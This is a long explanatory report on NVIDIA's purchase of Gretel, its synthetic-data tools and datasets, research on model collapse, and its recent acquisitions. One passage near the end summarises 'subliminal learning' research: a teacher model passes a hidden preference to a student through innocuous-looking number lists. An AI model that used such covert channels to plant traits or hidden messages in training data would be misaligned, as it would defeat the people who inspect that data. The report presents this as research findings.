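This is better evidence than a before-and-after score, because the model would have improved without RQA. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by 6.4 points during the extra training with the usual data, and using 8% RQA added another 2.4. The programming gains are less certain. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the largest gain is about seven more correct answers, and the model did worse on both programming tests with 8% RQA than with 4%.

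The published process has no validator or judge for the answers, so some of them are presumably wrong. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the new questions from the benefit of copying a much larger model's reasoning. The June slides give bigger gains for the science and maths data, including 4 points on MMLU-Pro and 5 in maths, but they include no test details, so the figures in the table are a better guide.

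### Nemotron-Personas

NVIDIA's best-known datasets made with Data Designer are collections of invented people, or personas. A developer can use them to make LLM-written data more varied, for example by asking what a retired electrician in Pittsburgh would want from a chatbot. The first release, in June 2025, covered the United States. *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, by Meyer and Corneil, reports that the series now covers seven countries and contains about 53 million personas.

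That figure counts descriptions rather than people. The first release had 100,000 records with six descriptions each, which NVIDIA counted as 600,000 personas. *Nemotron-Personas-USA*, released in October 2025, has six million personas and about 936 million tokens. The collection's page, *Nemotron-Personas*, lists one million rows for that set, which therefore describes one million invented Americans. The Indian set has 21 million personas in three million rows.

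To make a person, the software first draws scores for five personality traits, such as openness to new experiences. The scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 38% of people count as "average" on a given trait and about 7% as "very high". The software gives the LLM a short description of each trait instead of the number, because "exceptionally organized" is more useful to the LLM than a score of 72.

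It then draws the person's age, education, occupation, marital status and location. Drawing each of these separately could produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. NVIDIA uses a probabilistic graphical model instead, which is a set of linked probabilities taken from census tables and other statistics. A simplified version would be:

P(age, education, occupation) = P(age) × P(education given age) × P(occupation given age and education)

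An LLM uses all this to generate the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. It then writes short descriptions of the same person in different roles, such as worker, patient, traveller and cook.

The privacy risk is much lower than with Safe Synthesizer because NVIDIA starts from published statistics rather than individual people's records. Accuracy is a bigger concern. Census tables determine how many electricians in the dataset live in Pittsburgh, but the LLM generates their interests and financial habits. NVIDIA's prompt instructs the LLM to avoid stereotypes, but the output may still contain them. The announcement of the US dataset claims that it performs as well as real data on later tasks, but gives no test results.

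NVIDIA uses the personas in several parts of Nemotron's training. In tool-use data, one LLM plays a customer based on a persona and another plays the assistant. Personas also add variety to logic problems, ordinary chat, and requests that the model should refuse. To teach Nemotron 3 Super to handle long texts, NVIDIA joined many US records. At about 936 tokens per person, an example of 100,000 tokens would take 107 people. Because these people have nothing to do with each other, such an example is probably better for teaching a model to locate facts than to follow a long argument.

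Nobody has published a measurement of how much the personas themselves improve Nemotron. Meyer and Corneil point out that a small Japanese model trained partly on persona-based data ranked first on Nejumi, a Japanese leaderboard, but they do not report how the model would have done with the same amount of data made without personas.

### Nemotron-PII

Nemotron-PII, a dataset that Steier and three colleagues announced in October 2025, connects Gretel's two lines of work. It contains 100,000 synthetic documents, such as forms, emails and logs, half for training and half for testing. The documents cover more than 50 industries and contain over 55 types of personal detail, and the position of each detail is marked. NVIDIA based the people in them on Nemotron-Personas and used LLMs, including one from Mistral, to write the free text.

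Synthetic data suits this task well. Training a detector takes thousands of examples of names, medical record numbers and bank accounts in context, and companies can't share real documents full of them. The software that generates synthetic documents can also record where each invented detail is, so nobody has to mark them by hand.

NVIDIA used the dataset to train GLiNER-PII, the detector in Safe Synthesizer. It scored much better on the synthetic test documents than on outside collections, evidently because the synthetic documents were easier, or at least more like its training data. A company that tests a detector only on data from the generator that produced its training data will probably overestimate how well the detector works on the company's own files.

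### Who uses the tools outside NVIDIA?

Interest in Data Designer has grown quickly, but there is little public evidence of how outsiders use it. The GitHub project grew from 632 stars in mid-January 2026 to 2,023 in June. Developers use stars as bookmarks, so the counts measure attention, not regular use. Three outside contributors helped build a feature that publishes datasets directly to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and data. The personas have a modest audience there, with about 4,000 downloads shown for the US set and 3,600 for the Japanese set.

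*NeMo Data Designer* also mentions business applications and collaborations with outside partners, who had gaps in their own data. This is NVIDIA's account of its own partnerships. No company seems to have published results from a model it trained on Data Designer's output independently of NVIDIA.

The only outside assessment of Data Designer is in *Declarative Outcome-Conformant Synthesis* (2026), which presents software for making tables that match stated totals exactly and calls Data Designer its closest competitor. The paper did not test Data Designer directly. It tested two LLMs in a similar role within its own system, and each failed on different cases. The results became exact only when a conventional program took over from the LLM.

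That warning is fair for some uses. Data Designer's samplers control proportions only on average. This is fine for training a model on product reviews, but less suitable for test accounts in which 12 months of sales must add up to a known annual total, unless the user adds rules to enforce that total.

Data Designer is free, but it usually sends its prompts to a separate LLM, so outside users also have to consider whether that LLM's owner allows customers to train other models on its output. In its cashmere sweater example, NVIDIA deals with this by using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many LLMs and has a setting that restricts requests to those whose output customers may use for training.

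## Does training on synthetic data make models better or worse?

Models get worse when each one trains only on the previous model's output, but they can get much better when developers mix synthetic data with real data or have an independent way to check it.

*Nvidia Bets Big on Synthetic Data* described a dispute over this that began in July 2024, when *Nature* published evidence that LLMs deteriorate if researchers repeatedly fine-tune them on text from other models. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, shared the findings, commented that "there is no free lunch" and recommended combining synthetic data with data from people. One of Gretel's founders replied that the experiment was unlike anything developers do. Both had a commercial interest, since Scale AI relied on human workers and Gretel sold synthetic data.

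### The experiment that started the argument

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued the cycle for nine generations.

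The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated articles scored 20 to 28 points higher than that. This was still far below 115, so they had learned something, but their writing deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

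In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, and the decline was minor. The small amount of real data seemed to limit the decline, but these models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline faster. Beam search looks for the model's most probable continuations, so it removes variety in every generation, whereas random sampling keeps some of the less likely wording.

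### Why rare cases disappear first

Errors from three sources can build up over the generations: limited samples, models that are too simple for the data, and imperfect training. Limited samples alone are enough to cause collapse.

In the earlier example, five of 1,000 patients have a rare form of a disease. Suppose a perfect generator learns that exactly 0.5% of patients have it, then draws 1,000 new patients at random. On average five of them will have the rare form, but the number could easily be three or eight. If it is three, the next generator learns a rate of 0.3%, and nothing pulls the rate back towards 0.5%. If the number ever reaches zero, the rare form is lost permanently because the next generator has no examples of it to learn from.

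The chance of drawing no cases in the first generation is (1 − 0.005)^1000, or about 0.7%. The table shows how the risk grows if each generation trains only on the previous generation's output.

| Patients with the condition in the original 1,000 | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| 50 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 0.02% | 1% |

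The number of surviving cases becomes unreliable too. If the rare form is still present after 20 generations, the table will contain about 14 patients with it on average, instead of five.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data. They prove that when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, its spread eventually shrinks to zero.

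However, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) concludes that for simple distributions like these, forgetting is slow when there are many samples. In the hospital example, increasing the number of patients in each generation from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the chance of losing the rare form within 20 generations from 63% to about 1%.

### Gretel's reply

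Alex Watson, the founder who objected, called repeated training on purely synthetic data an "extreme scenario" in *Addressing Concerns of Model Collapse from Synthetic Data in AI* (August 2024), a post published a month after the Nature paper. His main objections were that the experiment discarded the data from earlier generations and added no new data, while developers normally keep their existing data and collect more. He also objected that the experiment used one small model throughout and had no quality control.

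The first two objections are strong. If the hospital keeps its original table, the five patients with the rare form stay in the training data. Watson could have strengthened his case by citing the version of the experiment with 10% real data.

The other two are weaker. A larger model cannot learn from cases no longer in its data, although it may have learned something about the disease in pre-training. Quality control would catch the jackrabbits but can't restore missing patients, and a filter that rejects unusual rows would remove rare cases even faster.

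Communications of the ACM (2025) reported that Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the Nature paper, considered model collapse important but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage suggested. Cretu, the privacy researcher whom Wired interviewed, considered the theory sound but thought developers might avoid collapse by adding fresh data in every round.

### What happens when developers keep the real data?

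Watson's post relied on Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, who tested his main point directly. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones. In the other, the researchers added them to everything that had come before. (OpenAI's models wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data was synthetic, but this does not affect the comparison.)

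Models of every size got worse with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, the researchers tested a synthetic collection that grew at the same rate but left out the original stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the original data didn't come only from having more data. The decline was also faster when the models chose likely words more often, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

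A simpler mathematical model, linear regression, shows why the two methods differ. If E is the expected error of a model fitted to the real data, the error after n generations is:

replacing: E × n

accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than 1.645 × E

After ten generations, the error is ten times E with replacement and 1.55 times E with accumulation. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its random errors have a tenth of the influence, and a hundredth once squared. If the hospital accumulated its tables this way, the rate of the rare disease would typically settle between 0.3% and 0.7%, however many generations followed.

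This limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. An error 64% higher than E may matter a lot. In another experiment the team ran, on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but lost smaller details such as glasses.

### The limits of accumulation

Training on all the accumulated data becomes more expensive with each generation, so a developer might use only a sample of it. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier study, tested this with samples of a fixed size. The models degraded gradually, which is much better than the rapid collapse that occurs when new synthetic data replaces the old data, but worse than the stable performance of models trained on all the data.

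Keeping the original data does not guarantee safety either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that adding synthetic data to the original data is safe under certain conditions, even as the real share approaches zero. One condition is that small changes to the model's parameters have smooth effects on its output, and they believe that neural networks mostly come close to meeting the conditions. But they also constructed cases that violate the conditions, where the first model is excellent and the second can fail badly even with all the original data still present. Because these cases were designed to fail, they are little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

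Developers would normally add new real data after the start, but none of these experiments did. This matters because *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) found that, in a simple model of categories, estimates get worse over the rounds when no fresh information comes in.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how much fresh real data is enough to prevent collapse. In their model, each new batch mixes real and generated samples without labelling them, much like pages collected from a web full of unlabelled AI text. They prove that the estimates converge on the truth if a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough.

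But convergence may be far too slow to be useful. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the estimated average improves as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it improves more slowly. This set-up implies that the squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(2(1 − α)), where α is the generated share and t is the number of equal batches so far. With 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many batches, instead of twice as many.

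Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that an "infinite data-generation engine" might keep its quality with a small amount of new information. Turgeman and Tirer's result supports that idea in principle, but it also suggests that such an engine could learn very slowly. Their proof covers only bell curves, though they found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator.

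Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict all this. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In their regression model, with a very large dataset, the synthetic data adds an error of about:

p² × mismatch

Here p is the synthetic share of the training data, and the mismatch measures how much the synthetic data differs from the real data. Adding more data in the same proportions cannot reduce this error. At p = 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, so a developer might never notice it. At p = 1/3, it is 11% of that error, which could matter.

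The results differ because Dohmatob and colleagues assume the generator has a fixed fault, while Turgeman and Tirer's generator also learns from the new real data and gradually corrects itself. A company that keeps generating its training data with one old model is closer to the first case.

Researchers also mean different things by "model collapse". *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, only error that grows without limit counts as collapse, so accumulation avoids it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) requires a model to be significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, some of the models trained on accumulated data might count as collapsed. But this definition assumes that the developer could have obtained more natural data. A developer who has run out needs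 to know whether adding synthetic data is better than adding nothing.

### How much can synthetic data help?

The largest controlled comparison here is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Meta and Virginia Tech. They trained more than 1,000 LLMs from scratch on different mixtures of web and synthetic text, then measured how well each predicted unseen English text on a range of subjects, excluding mathematics and code.

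A seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral generated the synthetic text in three ways. It rewrote web pages in clear prose like Wikipedia's, rewrote them as questions and answers, and composed new textbook chapters based on keywords and outlines from the web.

| Synthetic text | On its own | One third synthetic, two thirds web | Two thirds synthetic, one third web | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
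| Web pages in clear prose | No better than web text | Much better than web text | Similar to one third | About 30% |
| Web pages as questions and answers | No better than web text | Much better than web text | Similar to one third | About 50% for small models and datasets, falling towards 30% |
| New textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than web text | Often under 5% at small scale, rising with size |

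When the datasets were large, models trained on data that was one third rewritten text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text. This is strong evidence against the idea that all synthetic data harms models. Results with the synthetic textbooks were much more mixed, and Kang and colleagues saw some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. This is probably because a rewritten page keeps the content a person wrote, while a new textbook chapter depends mostly on what Mistral learned in training.

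Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, which contains a lot of badly written and repetitive material, so part of the improvement may come from making that text clearer. A comparison with carefully filtered web text would probably show a smaller gain. The use of unfiltered text may also explain why the result differs from Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, which assumes that the real training data comes from exactly the same source as the test data, whereas raw web pages do not perfectly match the test collections.

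Larger models didn't always write better training text. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters did better than the three-billion version, but the 70-billion version was no better than the eight-billion one, and its clear-prose rewrites were consistently worse. Kang and colleagues suggest that larger models may follow the instructions differently or write with less variety. The result is useful to developers because an eight-billion-parameter model is far cheaper to run over billions of web pages.

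The largest model in the experiments had three billion parameters and the largest dataset had 200 billion tokens, both small by current standards. Projections from the results suggest that larger models tolerate a high share of synthetic data less well. The study covered only one round of training, so it cannot rule out a decline over many generations of models. It also measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform tasks.

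NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC, a pre-training dataset, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. NVIDIA says other leading open datasets had improved quality by discarding about 90% of the text, which leaves too little for a long training run. Nemotron-CC combines several quality classifiers, synthetic text made by rewriting, and lighter filtering. NVIDIA reports that a model trained on it outperformed Llama 3.1 8B. Because NVIDIA made the three changes together, it is unclear from that result how much the synthetic text contributed.

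Corneil and Tramel made science questions for Nemotron and also trained a model without them for comparison, so their results are better evidence. The gains were useful but far smaller than one might expect from the speed-up in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

Some developers have gone further and removed web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens in eight languages, made from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. That is about 1.4 million synthetic tokens per article. The project's models don't need a separate fine-tuning stage because the dataset already includes instructions and worked reasoning. This approach gives developers much more control over which facts a model learns. But those facts can come only from the articles and the models that rewrote them, so the dataset contains far less information than its size suggests.

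### Why mathematics and code gain most

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether synthetic data is correct. Suppose an LLM answers 60% of a set of problems correctly. If it trains on all its own answers, 40% of the examples will teach it something wrong. A check changes that percentage according to this formula:

share correct after checking = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

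Here p is the share of answers that were correct to begin with, a is the chance that the check accepts a correct answer, and b is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If 60% of the answers start out correct, a program that accepts 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones raises that share to 99.3%. An LLM judge of legal advice that accepts 90% of good answers but also 60% of bad ones raises it only to 69%.

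The check adds information that the generator did not have, much as fresh real data does, so a model can improve by training on a selection of its own answers even though training on all of them might make it worse. According to Barzilai and Shamir, other researchers have found that even minimal feedback based on the truth can substantially reduce the risk of collapse.

Watson's post cites AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two Google DeepMind systems that together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 trained on about ten times as much data as its predecessor. Geometry suits training on synthetic data because a program can generate huge numbers of problems and verify the solutions.

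A program that checks only the final answer will accept correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Checking also makes hard problems rarer in the training data. If a model solves 90% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones, 1,000 attempts at each leave 900 easy examples and 50 hard ones. The developer would need 18 times as many attempts at the hard problems to get equal numbers. Otherwise, the filter would gradually remove the cases the model can learn most from.

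Generating data in a subject with checkable answers helps only if the answers are checked. In the Nemotron SQL dataset, a program tested whether each query was valid, but only LLM judges assessed whether it answered the question.

### Does it work for open-ended reasoning?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, argued in 2025 that the benefits would not extend much beyond fields where answers can be checked. He told Wired that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models seemed better at coding and maths, where developers can generate and validate "tons of synthetic data", but had been less effective at general reasoning in open-ended domains. Marcus agreed with Wang's criticism of synthetic data but not with the proposal to mix it with human data. He thought progress would require new kinds of AI model.

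Later experiments contradict the broadest version of this argument. Kang and colleagues found large gains on ordinary English text, excluding mathematics and code, even though no one checked the rewritten pages for accuracy. The answers to the science questions for Nemotron were also unchecked, yet training on them raised scores on MMLU-Pro's academic questions about as much as it raised maths scores.

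But neither experiment tests the kind of reasoning Marcus had in mind. Predicting text is not the same as reasoning, and each MMLU-Pro question has one right answer. A fair test would compare models trained with and without synthetic data on tasks such as planning a project or weighing a legal argument, with experts grading the results. Such work is hard to grade, which makes both the test and the training data expensive to produce. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones Marcus was judging, so his remark is a poor guide to what current models can do.

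### What a model inherits from its generator

A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's faults. Microsoft, which used synthetic data to train Phi-3, has warned that such data can "sometimes reduce accuracy and increase bias" in later tasks. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of Phi-4, Phi-3's successor, credited textbook-style data with improving reasoning but acknowledged that it might weaken the model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent information.

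Developers can look for such faults by checking facts or counting how often the text describes nurses as women. Mixing real text back in also helps. Faults that leave no visible sign in the data are much harder to deal with.

Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, the researchers told one LLM, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a second LLM, the student, only on these numbers, so someone reading its training data would have found nothing about cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

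The effect depends mainly on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that both start from the same pre-trained parameters. This suggests that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it generates, and that learning to imitate them pushes a nearly identical model towards the same preference. The same numbers would have a different effect on a model with different parameters, so they probably do not contain a hidden message that any model could decode.

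Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3 4B, so it isn't limited to one company's models.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Safe Synthesizer also uses. If so, pre-training and full fine-tuning should not transmit traits in this way. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. This leaves some doubt about whether the argument applies to the GPT models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

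Much of NVIDIA's own use of synthetic data probably carries little of this risk. For example, NVIDIA used Qwen to generate the science questions for Nemotron, and the two models do not share a base. An outside company could more easily meet both conditions by using a Nemotron model in Data Designer to generate examples and then fine-tuning the same model on them with LoRA. It could reduce the risk by generating the examples with a model from another family, but the fine-tuned model could still learn the generator's ordinary errors and biases.

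## Why would a chip maker buy a data company?

NVIDIA gave no reason for buying Gretel, so its motives have to be inferred from what its executives said that month and what it has done since. The evidence is strongest for two motives: improving NVIDIA's Nemotron models and hiring people who knew how to make training data. NVIDIA probably earns very little directly from Gretel's software, which also does little to tie customers to NVIDIA chips.

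### The "data problem"

At NVIDIA's annual developer conference on 18 March 2025, the day before Wired reported the purchase, chief executive Jensen Huang listed three problems that the company focused on. The first was "how do you solve the data problem?" The others were how to design models and how their performance improves with scale. According to AIwire's *Nvidia's Strategic Acquisitions Signal Push Toward Full-Stack AI Control* (2025), Huang then described how NVIDIA used synthetic data for robotics.

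Gretel generated synthetic tables and text, which are little help to a robot learning to pick up a cup, although the timing of the acquisition suggests a link to robotics. By 2022, NVIDIA already offered a tool for training robots, Omniverse Replicator, which generates images from simulated 3D scenes. To teach a warehouse robot to recognise pallets, a developer can have Replicator place pallets in thousands of positions, vary the lighting and camera angle, and produce an image each time. Because Replicator sets each pallet's position, it can label the images exactly without human help.

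For text, NVIDIA had released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, a set of open models with 340 billion parameters each that it promoted as a way to make training data. One model wrote answers to a developer's prompts. Another scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the developer kept the best. NVIDIA had used the same approach itself, and more than 98% of the data for the later stages of training the answering model was synthetic.

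NVIDIA already knew how to generate text data nine months before it bought Gretel, but it lacked convenient software around its models. A developer using Nemotron-4 still had to work out what to ask for, keep thousands of examples varied, and make each example internally consistent. NVIDIA also seems to have had no comparable product for tables of private data. Gretel had spent five years working on these problems.

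### Better data for Nemotron

The best evidence for this motive is how much NVIDIA's researchers now use Data Designer, the tool built on Gretel's core product, to make Nemotron's training data. This does not prove that NVIDIA planned this use in March 2025, when AIwire described it as a company that supported LLM developers and did not sell a proprietary LLM.

NVIDIA's later spending makes the motive more convincing. In 2026 it agreed to pay $6 billion, nearly 19 times the lowest reported price for Gretel, to license the software that the startup Poolside used to build its AI models. A company willing to spend that much on making models had good reason to buy a much cheaper data tool.

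NVIDIA gives the Nemotron models away and probably benefits by selling the chips that run them. Google runs its Gemini models largely on its own chips, and AIwire noted that other large cloud companies were also developing cheaper alternatives to NVIDIA's. If a few companies with their own chips supplied all the best models, NVIDIA would lose business. Good open models let everyone else run AI themselves, usually on NVIDIA hardware. In its results for the quarter ending January 2026, NVIDIA highlighted four companies that had cut AI costs by up to ten times by running open models on its Blackwell chips.

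### Is there money in the software?

Gretel's estimated 2023 revenue of $8.6 million is very little by NVIDIA's standards. In the quarter ending October 2026, NVIDIA took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. At that rate, data centre sales reach $8.6 million in less than 11 minutes.

NVIDIA has also mostly stopped trying to charge for the tools, since the code of both is now free.

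Free software can still be valuable to a chip maker. NVIDIA's programming platform, CUDA, is free, and so much AI software depends on it that switching to another company's chips can take a lot of work. *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, making a similar argument about that later purchase: "hardware-only companies get commoditized over time". In other words, customers who care only about the chip will eventually choose the cheapest one. The same reasoning could apply to Gretel if its tools make customers less likely to switch.

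### Does making data sell chips?

Huang thought so. At the March 2025 conference, Huang said synthetic data and AI models that train each other would increase the size of models and the amount of data, so "we're going to have to build even bigger GPUs". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that NVIDIA sells for AI.)

Generating data does take a lot of computing power compared with training on it. As a rule of thumb, an LLM needs about two calculations per parameter to generate a token, and about six per parameter to train on one. If G is the size of the model that writes the data and S is the size of the model that learns from it:

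generation cost ÷ training cost = (2 × G) ÷ (6 × S × share of drafts kept)

When the model that generates the data is the same size as the model trained on it, and the developer keeps every draft, generating the data takes a third as much compute as one pass of training on it. In the Nemotron SQL project, NVIDIA kept only 32% of the drafts. At that rate, generating the data takes slightly more compute than the training pass, not counting the prompts and the LLM judges. A generating model ten times larger would need ten times as much compute to produce the same data.

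But these are costs relative to training on the synthetic data alone, and the total is small. NVIDIA says Data Designer has processed more than 2.5 trillion tokens. Suppose each went through a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, on chips that manage 200 trillion useful calculations a second and rent for $3 an hour:

- 2 × 100 billion × 2.5 trillion = 5 × 10²³ calculations
- 5 × 10²³ ÷ 200 trillion = 2.5 billion seconds, or about 694,000 hours on one chip
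- 694,000 × $3 = about $2.1 million

NVIDIA's data-centre business takes in that much in under three minutes. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the chip demand that Data Designer creates directly is too small to explain the purchase.

The indirect effect on chip demand could be much larger. Since the best size for a model grows with the amount of text, doubling the text justifies about four times as much computing power for training. If developers ran out of text, they would have less reason to buy chips for bigger training runs, and synthetic data could delay that.

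However, NVIDIA might also benefit from a shortage of text, because developers can partly make up for it by spending more on computation. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text can speed up training, which by itself would reduce the number of chips developers need. Developers might use the saved computation to train larger models, but nobody can be sure that better data increases chip sales overall.

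### Does the software tie customers to NVIDIA?

Only Safe Synthesizer ties its users to NVIDIA's chips, and not very tightly. It requires an NVIDIA GPU, but its method doesn't, since other companies' chips can also fine-tune a small LLM with LoRA. A hospital that owns AMD chips would have to adapt the open code itself or rent an NVIDIA machine. Gretel used to sell a cloud service, so its customers didn't have to think about chips. In this respect, NVIDIA has narrowed their options.

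This requirement costs little to meet, though, since a typical job uses only a few dollars' worth of time on a rented chip. The job produces an ordinary table that works anywhere, so the hospital could then train its cancer model on AMD or Google chips.

Data Designer does little to lock developers into using NVIDIA's products. They can choose models from other providers, including ones that do not run on NVIDIA chips, and even competitors are allowed to copy the code. NVIDIA may still gain some goodwill and familiarity among developers.

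### Hiring the team

NVIDIA paid at least $4 million per employee, but that price also covered working software and customers, so it does not by itself show that NVIDIA wanted the people more than the product. The founders' later work is better evidence. Watson and Golshan now also work on software for AI agents, so their value to NVIDIA went beyond synthetic data.

The motives of hiring a team and improving Nemotron also overlap, because some of the people who built Gretel's tools now make datasets for NVIDIA's models. Recruiting a group that had already worked together for years would have taken NVIDIA time.

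NVIDIA has since found that it can get a company's people and technology without buying the company. Its Poolside deal combines a licence with job offers to 109 people, which comes to $55 million per offer. Most of the money presumably pays for the licence, so the per-offer figure is a poor measure of what NVIDIA thinks an engineer is worth.

### Where Gretel fits among NVIDIA's deals

The table lists Gretel and eight other software and AI deals that NVIDIA has made since 2024. Prices marked "reported" come from the press.

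| Company | What it does | Date | Price | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run:ai | Shares out work among AI chips | April 2024 | $700 million (reported) | Purchase | Completed December 2024 |
| Gretel | Makes synthetic data | March 2025 | More than $320 million (reported) | Purchase | Completed |
| Lepton AI | Rents out servers with NVIDIA chips | April 2025 | Several hundred million dollars (reported) | Purchase | Completed, according to press reports |
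| CentML | Makes AI models run more efficiently | June 2025 | Not disclosed | Purchase | Completed |
| Groq | Designs chips for running AI models | December 2025 | $20 billion (reported) | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Agreed; US investigation reported |
| Illumex | Works out what a company's data means | February 2026 | Not disclosed | Purchase | Completed |
| Kumo AI | Makes predictions from business data | May 2026 | Not disclosed | Purchase, according to unnamed sources | Founders now at NVIDIA |
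| Poolside | Builds AI models, mainly for programming | 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Non-exclusive licence, hiring and a minority stake | Agreed |
| Hugging Face | Hosts open models and datasets | September 2026 | $12.93 billion | Purchase | Not yet completed |

Gretel was one of the smaller deals. NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face for 40 times Gretel's minimum price. *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (Goldman, 2026) describes a spree of more than 100 startups in a couple of years, though that figure probably includes companies in which NVIDIA only took a stake.

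Illumex and Kumo are closest to Gretel's original business because both work with the data that companies keep in tables. Kumo's model can predict which customers are likely to leave, or who might default on a loan, without separate training for each task. Kumo had raised $37 million, and its users included DoorDash, Reddit and the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's. With Gretel, Illumex and Kumo, NVIDIA has people who can generate such tables, interpret them and make predictions from them. It has not announced a product that does all three.

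The Poolside terms come from the company's letter to its investors, in which it insisted that the deal was not an acquisition. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* reported that the three founders are staying and that NVIDIA is investing $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. If the investment buys ordinary new shares, NVIDIA will own about 7.7% of Poolside. Poolside used the licensed software, which it calls its Model Factory, to develop its own models, so the deal has the same purpose as NVIDIA's internal use of Data Designer.

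In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA was in early talks with Reflection AI, an American open-model developer in which it had already invested $800 million. According to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026), NVIDIA might buy the company, invest more, supply it with chips, or hire its staff and license its technology.

The other company is Inception, which makes diffusion language models. These refine many tokens at once, which can make them faster than ordinary LLMs. The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* cited three people who said the talks to buy Inception were advanced. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026) that the price includes performance awards for the new employees and that the technology could help Nemotron. A faster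 model would also make synthetic text cheaper to produce. Neither Reflection nor Inception appears to have announced an agreement by early December.

### Control of chips, models, data and distribution

Critics worry about the combined effect of these deals. A developer could soon use NVIDIA's Data Designer to make training data, fine-tune NVIDIA's Nemotron on NVIDIA chips, and publish the result on NVIDIA's Hugging Face. The developer might choose each step freely, but NVIDIA could make its products work best together or give competitors worse service.

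Hugging Face is the most important part of this concern. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Chhabra told Deutscher that NVIDIA could see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before this was widely known, and could use that information to plan future chips. AMD and Intel would be competing with a company that has this information about their shared customers.

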